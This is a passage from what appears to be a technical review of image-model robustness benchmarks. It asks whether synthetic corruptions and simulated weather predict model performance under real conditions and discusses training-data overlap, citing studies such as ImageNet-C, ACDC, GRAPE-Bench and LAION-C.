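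People have mostly applied this explanation after seeing the results, which weakens it. It is easy to find a likeness between embroidery and DeepAugment once the scores agree. A fair test would have several people rate how closely each corruption resembles each natural test set before any model is tested, then check whether the ratings predict the correlations.

### Six clusters of corruptions

If each corruption predicts only the natural shifts it resembles, a list should do better when its entries differ from one another. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested this idea. They began with an overlapping score, which measures how far training on one corruption helps with another. Let $R^m_c$ be the share of its clean accuracy that model $m$ keeps under corruption $c$. Take three models with the same architecture: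 $m_1$ trained with corruption $c_1$, $m_2$ trained with $c_2$, and a standard one, $s$, trained on clean images only. The score is

$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{s}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{s}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{s}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{s}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption divided by the benefit of training on the tested corruption itself. In an invented example, the standard model keeps 0.5 of its accuracy under either of two corruptions, and training on a corruption raises this to 0.9 for that corruption. If training on the first raises the second to 0.7, and training on the second raises the first to 0.6, the fractions are 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the score is 0.375.

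Laugros and colleagues computed this score for every pair among 40 corruptions and grouped the corruptions whose scores followed similar patterns. This produced six groups, though the number depends on a cut-off they chose. Five have an obvious theme (geometric changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artifacts and colour), and the sixth is mixed. They then checked the groups on 21 models with different architectures and training methods, measuring how much accuracy each model lost under each corruption. Across models, the accuracy losses for two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if the corruptions were from the same group and 0.10 if they were from different groups, so a model's accuracy loss under blur is almost useless for predicting its loss under a colour change.

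Next they assembled thousands of random lists and correlated each list's average with accuracy losses on five natural test sets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of sketches.

| Groups represented | Corruptions per group | Length of list | Average correlation with natural sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
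| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

Six corruptions from six groups predicted about as well as twelve from four. Lists with equal numbers from each group also did better than uneven ones. For lists of 12 drawn from all six groups, the average fell from 0.740 to 0.680 as the imbalance grew. ImageNet-C is fairly uneven, with almost half of its entries in noise and blur. The 18-entry lists beat both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P on average, but not on ImageNetV2, where the two older suites reached 0.86 and 0.92 and the new lists reached 0.79. Laugros and colleagues don't know why the older suites did better on ImageNetV2.

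Spreading a list over many groups is sensible advice, but the evidence for it is weaker than a table built from thousands of lists suggests, because all the lists share the same 21 models. With so few models, the true value behind a measured correlation of 0.7 could easily be 0.4 or 0.87. Comparing lists on the same models cancels some of that uncertainty, but a different selection of models might still shrink or reverse the increase from 0.668 to 0.716.

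Laugros and colleagues also report far higher correlations than Taori and colleagues, who found 0.25 between average corruption robustness and ImageNetV2. The main reason is probably that Laugros and colleagues measure robustness as the plain drop from clean to shifted accuracy and include ordinary models. In the invented example above, standard model A drops 13.3 points and standard model C drops 8.2, although neither has any effective robustness. Better models tend to drop less on every shift, so drops on different shifts correlate for the same reason that raw accuracies do. Laugros and colleagues say they checked that the models' clean accuracies were comparable, but the models range from a small ResNet-18 to a large network pretrained on Instagram images, so general quality could easily account for part of the 0.75.

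### Crowd-counting models and 253 pairs

Hasan and Peng (2026) ask a similar question about crowd-counting models in *CrowdCC*. The benchmark applies 23 corruptions at three severities to 2,432 images from four datasets. The corruptions are grouped into six families that follow the stages of producing an image: weather and shadow, lens and motion, sensor and exposure, compression and transmission, clutter in the scene, and loss of visibility. Seven of the corruptions hide or remove people, so Hasan and Peng adjust the correct count for those to avoid penalizing the model for missing people who are no longer visible.

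They tested 26 models and measured how much each corruption raised each model's counting error on each dataset, relative to its error on clean images. They then checked how similarly each pair of corruptions ranked the models. Of the 253 pairs, only eight had a rank correlation of at least 0.80, and only one of those exceeded 0.90. Dropping a corruption from this list would therefore nearly always lose some information about which models are robust.

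The families are less distinct than Laugros and colleagues' clusters. The median correlation was 0.659 within a family and 0.506 between families, and the most correlated pair, lens flare and haze at 0.944, come from different families. This makes sense because both wash out contrast, although flare arises in the lens and haze in the air. Grouping corruptions by physical cause helps an engineer decide what to repair, but grouping them by their effect on models, as Laugros and colleagues did, is better for shortening a list without losing much.

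The figure of 0.506 is probably too high. Each corruption's profile mixes four datasets, and on one of them, ShanghaiTech B, errors on clean images are so small (a median of about 8 people, against 63 on its sister dataset) that the relative increase in error tends to look large under any corruption. This makes all the corruptions look more alike than they would within a single dataset. Hasan and Peng state that they did not validate the benchmark on naturally degraded images, so these correlations are all between synthetic corruptions.

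### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Taori and colleagues' full comparison using models from 2025 and 2026. The newer evidence is scattered and mostly concerns related questions.

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares vision transformers trained in three ways: from scratch, by fine-tuning, and by distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another. The three ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts. On ImageNet-C, the fine-tuned model scored 75 percent, the model trained from scratch scored 72, and the distilled models came last with about 71. This is only weak evidence, because two of the three conditions had a single training run, and one distilled model gained 6.1 points on ImageNet-C just by completing its training schedule, which is more than the gap between any two conditions.

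Dünkel and colleagues provide a little evidence in the other direction. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mixture of ImageNet photographs and their own generated images, which had shifts such as snow and cartoon styles. Its accuracy improved on a shifted dataset of real images, without a significant loss on ordinary ImageNet.

Corruptions can also serve as a measuring scale. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled images from its output probabilities. Put these in a table $P$ with one row for each of $n$ images and one column for each of $k$ classes. The score is

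$$\frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}},$$

where $\|P\|_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the table's singular values. With two images and two classes, the score is 1 if the model confidently puts the images in different classes, 0.71 if it confidently puts both in the same class, and 0.5 if it is undecided about both. High scores therefore need predictions that are both confident and varied.

Deng and colleagues computed the score for each ImageNet-C corruption and severity, and fitted a line relating the score to true accuracy. Natural test sets such as ImageNetV2 fell close to that line, so the engineer could use it to get a reasonable estimate of accuracy on unlabelled photographs. For confidence-based methods, including the threshold method of Garg and colleagues, results on sketches and ObjectNet fell further from the fitted lines. Deng and colleagues' method comes close to the stronger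 kind of prediction, which gives a number instead of a ranking, but it requires images from the new conditions. It also doesn't test whether a model that is accurate on ImageNet-C is accurate elsewhere.

They also used such scores to rank different models on one unlabelled test set. On ImageNetV2, the threshold method's scores had a rank correlation of 0.99 with true accuracy across 180 ImageNet models and 90 vision-language models. On the tissue samples of Camelyon17, with 45 models, the correlation was 0.11 for the threshold method and 0.77 for the nuclear norm. Miller and colleagues' linear trend also failed to hold on Camelyon17, so a method that ranks models almost perfectly on ordinary photographs may fail on medical images.

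Corruptions may also give a misleading picture of how a model's confidence changes when its accuracy falls. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tests models on unseen subtypes of a familiar class, such as dog breeds absent from the training data. For each dataset, the researchers adjusted the severity of the ImageNet-C corruptions until they lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did. The matched corruptions lowered its confidence by an average of 17.3 points, compared with 9.9 for the unseen subtypes. If an engineer used corrupted images to set an alarm for a 15-point drop in average confidence, it would go off for a typical corruption but not for the new breeds, although the model makes just as many additional mistakes on them.

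## Simulated weather and darkness compared with real conditions

A failure catalogue should at least predict how models perform in the conditions its entries name. A model that does well on the "fog" entry, for example, should also do well in real fog. If it doesn't, the catalogue fails even for the shifts it lists. Checking this requires running the same models on simulated and real bad weather, which several groups have done, mostly with street scenes.

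### Labelling what the fog hides

Images of real bad weather are expensive to label. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected 4,006 images from several days of driving in Switzerland, about a thousand each of fog, night, rain and snow. Each recording had only one of these conditions, and they kept only the stretches where it was intense. They also drove the same routes in clear daylight and used GPS to match the views.

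Simulated fog reuses existing labels, but real foggy images need new ones, and it is often impossible to tell what is behind the fog. The annotators first labelled what they could make out, then used the matching clear image and the surrounding video to fill in the rest. This took 3.3 hours per image on average, or about 13,000 hours in all.

ACDC has the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so a model trained on clear Cityscapes images can be tested on both datasets. But the datasets differ in more than weather. ACDC was recorded in Switzerland with a GoPro, mounted behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, while Cityscapes was recorded mostly in Germany. Part of any drop in a model's score on ACDC may therefore come from the change of camera or location rather than the weather.

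### Snow predicts snow, but fog barely predicts fog

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on Cityscapes-C and ACDC. They tested 26 combinations of architecture and backbone, all trained only on clear Cityscapes images. The models label every pixel, and the scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions.

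| Score on Cityscapes-C | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All four | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

The last column is a rough translation of the correlations. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the chance that a random pair of models comes out in the same order on both is

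$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

Synthetic snow gets far more pairs of models right than the 50 percent expected by chance, even though it looks quite different from real snow to a person. Synthetic fog does only a little better than chance. The frost program, which lays a picture of frost over the image, predicts real fog better than the fog program does. That may be partly luck, since with 26 models a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.65 could produce the fog figure. But the fog program also ignores distance, which is a physical reason to expect it to do poorly.

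The brightness corruption in ImageNet-C is a poor test of how models handle night conditions, because it makes images lighter. ImageNet-C has no entry for darkness, so it doesn't cover night.

Agnihotri and colleagues used only severity 3 because they considered severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. Sakaridis and colleagues kept only images of intense weather, so a different severity might have matched the real fog better. Rankings can change with the strength of the shift, as they did in *CNS-Bench*, so the 0.349 figure applies to simulated fog at severity 3 and not to the fog program in general.

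The scores also measure raw accuracy rather than effective robustness, so general model quality raises every correlation. This makes the 0.759 for the average less impressive and the 0.349 for fog worse. Agnihotri and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the average that researchers needn't photograph bad weather to test robustness. A correlation of 0.759 leaves about 42 percent of the variation in real scores unexplained, and the comparison lacks an obvious baseline, which is how well clean Cityscapes scores would have predicted the real ones.

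### Generated weather against a clean baseline

Loiseau and colleagues did include that baseline. They tested 40 segmentation models, all trained only on Cityscapes, on generated street scenes. To make the scenes, they trained an add-on for Stable Diffusion, using only Cityscapes images, that makes the generator follow a label map. They gave it label maps from the Cityscapes validation set and captions ending in "in snow", "in night" and so on. The generator draws a new street with the road, cars and people where the map marks them, so the map also provides the correct labels for scoring the models. About 500 images per condition were enough for stable results.

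The table shows how each score correlates with the score on real images. The real fog, rain, snow and night images come from ACDC, and the images of Indian streets come from a separate driving dataset.

| Real condition | Clean Cityscapes score | Score on generated images | Same, with a larger generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Rain | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
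| Night | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Indian streets | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

Generated images help most where clean scores are least informative. By the same rough formula, ranking by clean scores would order 63 percent of pairs correctly at night, while ranking by scores on generated night scenes would order 82 percent correctly. In fog, the default generator was no better than the clean score, but an older simulator that computes fog from physics and scene depth reached 0.82.

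The two studies used different models, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. But clean scores correlate at 0.78 with scores in real fog, while scores under ImageNet-C's fog correlate at 0.349, so testing on that fog may be worse than not simulating fog at all. For snow, simulated scores correlate at 0.867 with real ones, well above the clean baseline of 0.54, so testing on simulated snow probably does give engineers new information.

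In one example, generated snow is a good enough proxy to correct a misleading ranking from clean images. A DeepLab model scores 80.8 on clean images and a SETR model 76.9, but in real snow DeepLab falls to 45.0 and SETR only to 61.7. On generated snow they score 40.7 and 46.5, so an engineer using those scores would have picked the right model for snow but expected a lead of about 6 points instead of about 17.

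The larger generator raised the correlation for fog from 0.77 to 0.89 and lowered it slightly for snow and night. Knowing which generator to trust for fog required labelled images of real fog, which the method is supposed to replace. Loiseau and colleagues also generated floods, fires and roads covered in autumn leaves, for which there was no real dataset to compare with. Generated tests would be most useful in those cases, but the evidence for them is extrapolated from rain, snow and night.

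### Looking real

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) gives evidence that a simulation that looks more real does not always predict better. Mohamed and Huang's program, Clear2Fog, estimates the distance to everything in a photograph and adds fog using the standard optical formula. It is designed to avoid the blue and green tints of earlier simulators. In a test with 22 people and 20 pairs of images, each pair had one image from Clear2Fog and one from an older simulator, with equally thick fog. People chose the Clear2Fog image as more realistic 93 percent of the time.

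The fog that people preferred did not produce better detectors. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on each kind of simulated fog, then trained them further on real foggy photographs. Average precision was 0.279 with the older simulator and 0.272 with Clear2Fog, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Both simulators used the same distance estimates in this test, so the two fogs were more alike than the ones people had judged. Mohamed and Huang suggest that people judge realism by overall colour and consistency, while a detector relies on the features of particular objects.

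Vision-language models can now also judge how realistic simulated weather looks. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), a jury of these models accepted 93.3 percent of real rain images and the same share of the best generated ones. For snow, it accepted 91.7 percent of real images and 92.5 percent of generated ones. A second test, based on a network's internal representations, still found a gap between real and generated images. Detectors also work from internal representations, so the second test may be more relevant to predicting their errors, but neither test measures those errors.

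Hasan and Peng used real weather to set the strength of their synthetic rain and snow for crowd counting. They chose two measurable visual features for each and required the values at every severity level to fall within the middle 80 percent of those found in real rainy or snowy photographs. This makes the severity levels less arbitrary but, as they note, doesn't test whether models rank the same way in real weather as in the synthetic versions.

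### Two trackers and a dark evening

Simulated weather can also mislead engineers about systems that follow a scene over time. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) tracks a camera's position from its video while building a map of the surroundings. A small error in one frame carries over into later ones, so a corruption can do lasting harm. In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) tested three SLAM systems on 115 corrupted versions of one drive through Karlsruhe and on four real drives from another dataset.

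The main error measure is the typical distance between the estimated and the true path. If $p_i$ is the camera's true position at moment $i$ and $\hat p_i$ the estimate, the absolute pose error is

$$\mathrm{APE}=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|p_i-S\hat p_i\right\|^2},$$

where $S$ is the shift, rotation and change of scale that best fits the estimated path to the true one. Scale has to be part of the fit because a single camera can't tell a small movement near small objects from a large movement near large ones.

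ORB-SLAM2, the oldest of the three systems, tracks hand-designed image features and often failed to return a path. Under simple image filters, it returned a usable one in only 37 of 63 attempts. The two learned systems, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, returned a path every time, but it was often more than 100 metres off. For a vehicle, this can be worse than losing tracking altogether, because a confident wrong position may not trigger the fallback that lost tracking can.

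A team choosing between the two learned trackers, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, would pick a different one depending on the kind of corruption it tested. DPVO had the lower error in 30 of 43 settings with simple filters such as noise, blur and brightness. DROID-SLAM had the lower error in all 33 settings with depth-aware effects in the style of 3D Common Corruptions, such as fog, rain and low light, and in 14 of the 15 settings that combined two effects.

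Thomas and colleagues then compared the combined corruptions with real drives. The table shows which tracker had the lower error and by how much.

| Real drive | Combined corruption | Under the corruption | On the real drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy afternoon | Rain and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 18.0 m | DROID-SLAM by 16.4 m |
| Cloudy winter morning | Fog and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 2.3 m | DROID-SLAM by 5.2 m |
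| Cloudy evening | Brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 5.5 m | DPVO by 10.9 m |

Thomas and colleagues conclude that structured rain and fog preserve the ranking found in real conditions, while a simple simulation of evening light doesn't. Two matches out of three only weakly support the claim about rain and fog. The combined corruptions favoured DROID-SLAM every time, so always choosing DROID-SLAM would have matched two of the three real results without any simulation. The winter drive was cloudy, not foggy, so the study never compared simulated fog with real fog.

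The evening result conflicts with the idea that more realistic corruptions are better predictors. DPVO outperformed DROID-SLAM on the real evening, but DROID-SLAM did better under the depth-aware low-light effect, which is meant to imitate darkness, at every severity tested. The plain brightness filter matched the real result at every severity tested, presumably by accident. Thomas and colleagues point out that real evenings bring headlights, automatic exposure and uneven light, which changes in brightness and contrast don't reproduce.

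The route may affect the results as much as the light does. On clean video, DPVO was much better than DROID-SLAM on one Karlsruhe route, and DROID-SLAM was better on another. Each real condition is a single drive on its own route, so the route or its traffic, rather than the light, could have caused the reversal in the evening. The 33 depth-aware settings were each run once, all on the same route, so they provide much less evidence than 33 independent tests would.

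Higher severity did not reliably mean greater difficulty. DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 to 87.9 metres as the depth-aware rain went from severity 1 to severity 5.

### A high correlation with the wrong choices inside it

The largest recent comparison, *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested 23 open-weight models that answer questions about video. It used 10,841 corrupted videos and 572 videos of real driving, mostly in rain, snow, fog or darkness. Each video comes with three multiple-choice questions of increasing difficulty, from whether the car stopped for a red light to how many vehicles were waiting in a queue.

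The simulated rain and snow combine several layers of moving particles with haze and changed lighting. The rain also adds rough reflections on the road, but the snow never settles on the ground. Simulated night dims the scene and adds approximate headlights, street lamps, glare and noise. Each effect has only one strength.

Google's Gemma 4-31B answered a higher percentage of questions correctly than Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2-32B in all four simulated driving conditions, but a lower percentage in all four real ones.

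| Condition | Gemma, simulated | Cosmos, simulated | Gemma, real | Cosmos, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 70.8 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Snow | 68.8 | 65.4 | 72.5 | 77.7 |
| Night | 74.7 | 67.9 | 73.2 | 80.2 |
| Fog | 73.1 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 87.3 |

Gemma also lost less accuracy than Cosmos when the simulated weather was added to the clean videos, so comparing their relative robustness would have given no warning.

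Yet across all 23 models, overall accuracy on the two sets agrees well. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank on the corrupted videos and its rank on the real ones, the rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times301.5}{23\times528}\approx0.85.$$

Even with a correlation of 0.85, the benchmark can mislead someone choosing a model. In 40 of the 253 possible pairs of models, or about one in six, the model with the higher accuracy on corrupted videos has the lower accuracy on real ones. The correlation comes largely from easy comparisons. The models range from 0.8 billion to 125 billion parameters, and it is easy to guess without a corruption benchmark that the largest Qwen model will beat the smallest. Someone choosing a model usually has to decide between close competitors, where a wrong order is much more likely.

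The simulated weather added nothing to the ranking of these models, because accuracy on the clean videos predicts real accuracy just as well. Adding each model's reported loss in accuracy back to its score gives its accuracy on the same videos without corruption, which has a rank correlation of about 0.87 with real accuracy. For the driving videos alone, the correlation with real accuracy is about 0.87 for both corrupted and clean accuracy.

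The reversals may have a cause other than weather. The simulated driving set is built from accident videos with machine-written questions, while the real set uses other driving footage with questions that people wrote or revised. The models were also given different amounts of video. Gemma received at most 32 frames per clip, while Cosmos received about two per second, or 60 for a 30-second clip. The reversals that He and colleagues single out all involve Cosmos models moving up. For example, the smaller Cosmos-Reason2-8B trails MiniCPM-V 4.5 in every simulated driving condition but leads it in every real one. Something about the real set seems to suit the Cosmos family. Testing the models on clear-weather clips from the same real sources would help show whether weather is the cause.

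The reversals are weak evidence against the rain and snow programs in particular, because the streets, cameras and questions changed along with the weather. The benchmark is still a poor predictor, since a team that picks a model from a simulated test will face those other changes too, and the simulated results favoured the wrong model when they were present.

### Training on simulated weather

Simulated weather might still be useful for training even where it is a poor test, though the older results for fog are discouraging. In tests by Sakaridis and colleagues, a model trained on synthetic fog scored 45.6 on real fog, while RefineNet, trained on clear images, scored 46.4. A third model, trained on both synthetic and real foggy scenes, scored 51.2.

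Real bad-weather images are much better training material than clear ones, even for other kinds of bad weather. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained a network on real fog images from the ACDC dataset instead of clear Cityscapes images, its score rose from 45.7 to 68.7 in fog, from 42.0 to 59.1 in snow and from 25.0 to 40.7 at night. Some of the improvement must come from learning ACDC's camera and streets, which all four of its conditions share.

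Mohamed and Huang got a similar result for synthetic fog on a far larger scale, with 270,000 training images. On real fog, a detector trained on clear images had an average precision of 0.065. Training on Clear2Fog images with one thickness of fog gave 0.063, and training on a mixture of thicknesses gave 0.059. All three scores are very low, probably because the real photographs also came from a different camera and region. A difference that large could hide a modest benefit from training on synthetic fog.

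The next experiment trained models on synthetic fog first and then on real fog. At the default learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network, this did worse than training on real fog alone (0.245 and 0.249 against 0.255). With a rate ten times higher, it did slightly better (0.257 and 0.261). But the real-fog baseline still used the default rate, so part of that small gain may come from tuning the rate.

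The most encouraging result comes from GRAPE-Bench. Training Qwen3.5-9B on about 31,000 questions about corrupted videos raised its accuracy on the real driving videos from 76.7 to 81.1 percent. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points in rain, 4.5 at night, 4.1 in snow and 2.8 in fog. The training used no real video. It isn't clear how much of this solid improvement comes from the simulated weather, because most of the training videos show daily life with corruptions such as blur or a wet lens. Accuracy on the easier questions also rose mostly within the first 3,000 examples, so the model may have been learning how to answer this style of question. Training it on the clean versions of the same videos would show how much the corruptions contributed.

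Training the model to fit the simulated videos more closely undid the benefit. The table shows accuracy on held-out simulated videos and on real videos for three training runs from the same starting point.

| Learning rate | Passes through the data | Simulated accuracy | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | Half | 85.7% | 77.8% |
| 0.0003 | Two | 87.4% | 75.0% |
| 0.00001 | Two | 87.3% | 81.8% |

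The second model scores highest of the three on simulated videos, so an engineer choosing by those scores would pick it. The third is practically tied with it there, but the two are almost seven points apart on real videos, and the second does worse in real conditions than the model did before any training.

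## Models whose training data already contain the listed corruptions

The ImageNet-C rule against training on the 15 test corruptions does little to keep them out of web-scale training data. The web contains many photos that are foggy, over-compressed or blurred by camera shake, as well as drawings, so a developer who scrapes it trains on such images unintentionally.

A model trained on blurred images may handle blur very well, which benefits its users. But its blur score measures performance on a corruption it was trained on, so it is weaker evidence of how the model will handle corruptions absent from its training data. A published list of corruptions also becomes less informative as a test over time, because developers tune models to it and its images go online, where they can be scraped into later training sets.

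### ImageNet-C look-alikes on the web

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that most of ImageNet-C is no longer new to models trained on collections like LAION-400M, an open set of about 400 million captioned web images. They searched LAION for the names of the corruptions and related terms, and easily found look-alikes for noise, blur, weather and digital damage. Such images therefore exist, but nobody counted them, and a search would turn up a corruption whether it appeared in one image in ten or one in ten million.

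They also measured how far each test set lies from LAION, using the Fréchet inception distance. A network turns every image into a list of numbers, and each dataset is then summarised by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those lists:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

The LAION-C paper reports a distance from LAION of about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for its new test set, LAION-C. That fits the paper's argument, but harsher distortion also tends to raise the distance, whether or not LAION already contains similar distortions.

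The remaining evidence that LAION-C's corruptions are less familiar to models than ImageNet-C's is that models level off at high accuracy on ImageNet-C but vary widely on LAION-C. This is weak evidence, because a corruption can be difficult without being unfamiliar. For example, very thick fog makes an image hard to classify however many foggy images a model has trained on.

ImageNet-C can also still expose weaknesses in models trained on web images. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match web images with their captions, on ImageNet-C's corruptions. Gaussian noise visibly lowered accuracy from severity 3 and shot noise from severity 4. No other corruption did so consistently across several networks. This may be because people seldom post photographs that noisy.

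### Six distortions meant to be rare

Li and colleagues wanted distortions that would be rare even in web-scale data. They applied six such distortions, at five strengths, to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs in 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and chair, which gave 131,040 images.

| Distortion | What the program does | Weakest to strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar average colour | Tile size 4 to 28, presumably in pixels |
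| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 regions to 20 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short strokes that follow its edges | 224 columns to 60 |
| Geometric shapes | Scatters squares, circles and stars over the picture | 150 shapes to 1,000 |
| Stickers | Pastes in small patches of other photographs | 100 patches to 1,200 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of the squares in a 14 by 14 grid | Changes of 50 to as much as 255 |

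It is safer to call these corruptions rare in the training data than absent from it, because photomosaics and glitch art are established genres online and the glitch program was inspired by a public tool.

Li and colleagues set the top severity level at the point where either people or a standard vision transformer did no better than chance, then picked lower levels that gave a gradual decline. This ties severity to difficulty, unlike ImageNet-C's settings, but it also means the test is designed to produce low scores. They also favoured harder distortions because current models did well on simpler ones in early trials. A model's average on LAION-C may therefore understate its accuracy on a typical new distortion.

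The most strongly distorted images look impossible to classify, so Li and colleagues checked that they still contained enough information. They fine-tuned a large vision transformer on about 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its average accuracy on mosaic, vertical lines, glitches and the checkerboard rose from 64 to 92 percent. The paper gives conflicting figures for the model's accuracy on shapes and stickers before this training. The gain also shows how quickly LAION-C would lose its value if developers trained on it. Li and colleagues ask them not to, but the images are publicly available.

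### Nineteen people against the models

For comparison, 19 students classified the distorted images in a darkened booth. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. After practising on different distortions, each student did 600 trials, with a small bonus for accuracy. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over the five distortion strengths. The two EVA models are large vision transformers.

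| | Mosaic | Lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA giant | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA-02 large | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
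| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

The best models match or beat the best people. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" combines results from at least three people, which makes the models' average more impressive. Current models may well do better than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were superseded long ago.

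Nearly all of the models' lead comes from the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. At full strength the stickers hide about 92 percent of the object, and Li and colleagues think the models succeed by using the remaining background. For example, a strip of water suggests a boat. This works for ImageNet photographs, where boats are usually on water, but it would work poorly for noticing a horse on a road. The models and people also tend to fail on different images. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 means mistakes on exactly the same images, agreement between the models and people ranged from about 0 to 0.4.

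The stickers may also be less new to the EVA models than they seem. Both models learned during pretraining to fill in hidden parts of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of training could explain the good results on hidden objects. If so, the models got relevant practice from the training method, which a search of the training images would not reveal.

The results are still encouraging. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks performed close to chance on a single unfamiliar kind of noise, and the best models now do far better than chance on six distortions that were probably rare in training. It is harder to say how well they would do on a seventh, because EVA giant's accuracy ranges from 49 to 97 percent across the six, and five of its scores wouldn't be enough to predict the other. The best model outperforms people but still mislabels about a third of the images,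 so it isn't yet reliable.

A corruption benchmark can still rank models after it has saturated. Among 40 models with at least 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between ImageNet-C and LAION-C was 0.66. If there are no ties, this means that 83 percent of model pairs, or $(1+\tau)/2$, are in the same order on both benchmarks. But ImageNet-C may add no information beyond accuracy on clean images. Li and colleagues list both clean and LAION-C accuracy for 16 classifiers, and ranking these by clean accuracy matches the LAION-C order for 110 of the 118 untied pairs (93 percent). Among the ten most accurate classifiers, which are harder to order, it matches for 38 of 44 pairs (86 percent).

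### Removing look-alikes from the training data

LAION-C changes the test but not the models. Changing the training data while keeping the test fixed gives better evidence about what familiarity contributes to performance. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) did this for CLIP, but tested on sketches, artistic renditions and photographs rather than corruptions.

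There was reason to suspect that familiarity with the test images helped CLIP on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings. LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1 percent of these drawings, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of 0.04 percent. CLIP correctly classified up to 69 percent of the sketches with a duplicate in LAION and 35 percent of those with no close counterpart.

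To remove this advantage, they made LAION no more similar to the tests than ImageNet is. Let $s(t,x)$ be the similarity of test image $t$ and training image $x$, as measured by a CLIP network. They deleted every LAION image $x$ for which some test image $t$ satisfied

$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t,z).$$

If the ImageNet image closest to a sketch of a toucan has a similarity of 0.6 to it, every LAION image whose similarity to the sketch is above 0.6 is removed. This filter cut 12.4 million of the 201 million images in deduplicated LAION plus ImageNet. CLIP was then trained from scratch on the rest.

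| Test set | Accuracy before pruning | Accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.2 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 72.9 | 67.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| ObjectNet | 44.0 | 44.4 |

The drops in accuracy are small. An ImageNet-trained model with similar clean accuracy would be expected to score about 14 percent on the sketches, so CLIP kept most of its lead. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that highly similar images are not the main reason for CLIP's results. They also noted, as a limitation of the experiment, that deleting the look-alikes of a dog sketch leaves many other sketches in the training data.

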